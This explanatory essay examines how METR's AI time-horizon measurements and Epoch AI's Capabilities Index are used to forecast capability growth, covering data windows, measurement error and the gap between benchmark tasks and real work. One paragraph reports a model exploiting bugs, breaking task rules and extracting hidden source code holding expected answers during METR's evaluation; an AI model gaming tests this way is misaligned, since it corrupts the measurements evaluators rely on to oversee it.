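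A lower bound can show that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. If the true horizon was 17 hours, the forecast from the shortest window was very accurate. If it was 60 hours, growth had sped up again and the forecasts from all three windows were far off. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed humans on five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

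Cheating made later models harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or broke a task's rules. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five separate tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly.

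*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but they make old and new horizons harder to compare. METR can retest an old model on new tasks only while someone still offers access to it. It retested 14 of 33 models for the January update.

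### Whether growth sped up in 2024

Part of the apparent break could come from the scale used to measure task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task equally harder for AI. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so a window that starts in 2024 includes some of that easier growth.

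But growth stayed fast after the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That implies a doubling time of about 113 days, which is longer than the 88.6 days from the shortest window but much shorter than the 196.5 days from the whole record. The estimate depends on two noisy measurements.

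Errors in the human times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the slope, but didn't have the data to check.

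The research group Epoch AI dates a similar speed-up more precisely, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and so depends less on any single set of tasks. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. By that rule, this task length would have doubled about every 230 days before April 2024 and every 122 days since.

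These figures support a break and suggest that METR's shortest window somewhat overstates the new rate. But they are not a fully independent test, because both measures follow many of the same models, so one unusually good model raises both. The rule of thumb also comes from models in METR's sample. The date of the break is less certain than a specific month and year suggest, since Pesaran and Timmermann note that forecasters commonly estimate the timing and size of breaks poorly. Searching for the date that best divides the data also tends to exaggerate the difference between the periods before and after it.

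The same question arises with each shorter window. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The gap could be a further acceleration, a difference in the models each organisation counts, or noise. A comparison of two periods also depends on the earlier one. METR found that Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the preceding period may have been unusually slow.

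### From benchmark tasks to real work

No choice of window helps if benchmark tasks differ from the work a forecaster cares about. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can usually score them. Naam compared them with what AI companies report about their own research. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

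OpenAI's figures for longer tasks support the same conclusion. Its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. They complete 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two current rates crosses 50% at a task length of a little over two hours, far below the 16 hours or more that METR reported for Mythos Preview.

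If real tasks were always harder by the same factor, the doubling time would still hold and only the dates of milestones would change. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the benchmark trend too fast for real work whichever years of data the forecaster fitted. However, OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks of the same length, the company's figures understate progress.

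### Forecasting further ahead

The choice of data window matters least for the forecasts that people can check soonest. Over 73 days, the slowest and fastest of METR's trends differed by only two and a half hours in predicted task length. Continued for a year from Opus 4.5, they give about 19 and 93 hours. After two years, they give about 70 and 1,600 hours, or two weeks and most of a year of human work.

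It is also less clear that recent models are the closest precedents for a model two years away. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. METR's later review of Anthropic found no sign of a major obstacle over the next twelve months, but METR had little confidence in that conclusion. A forecaster who expected one more year at the fast rate and then a year at the long-run rate would forecast a task length of about 340 hours. That forecast uses both windows, but it also depends on a guess about when the fast period will end, which the fitted lines don't show.
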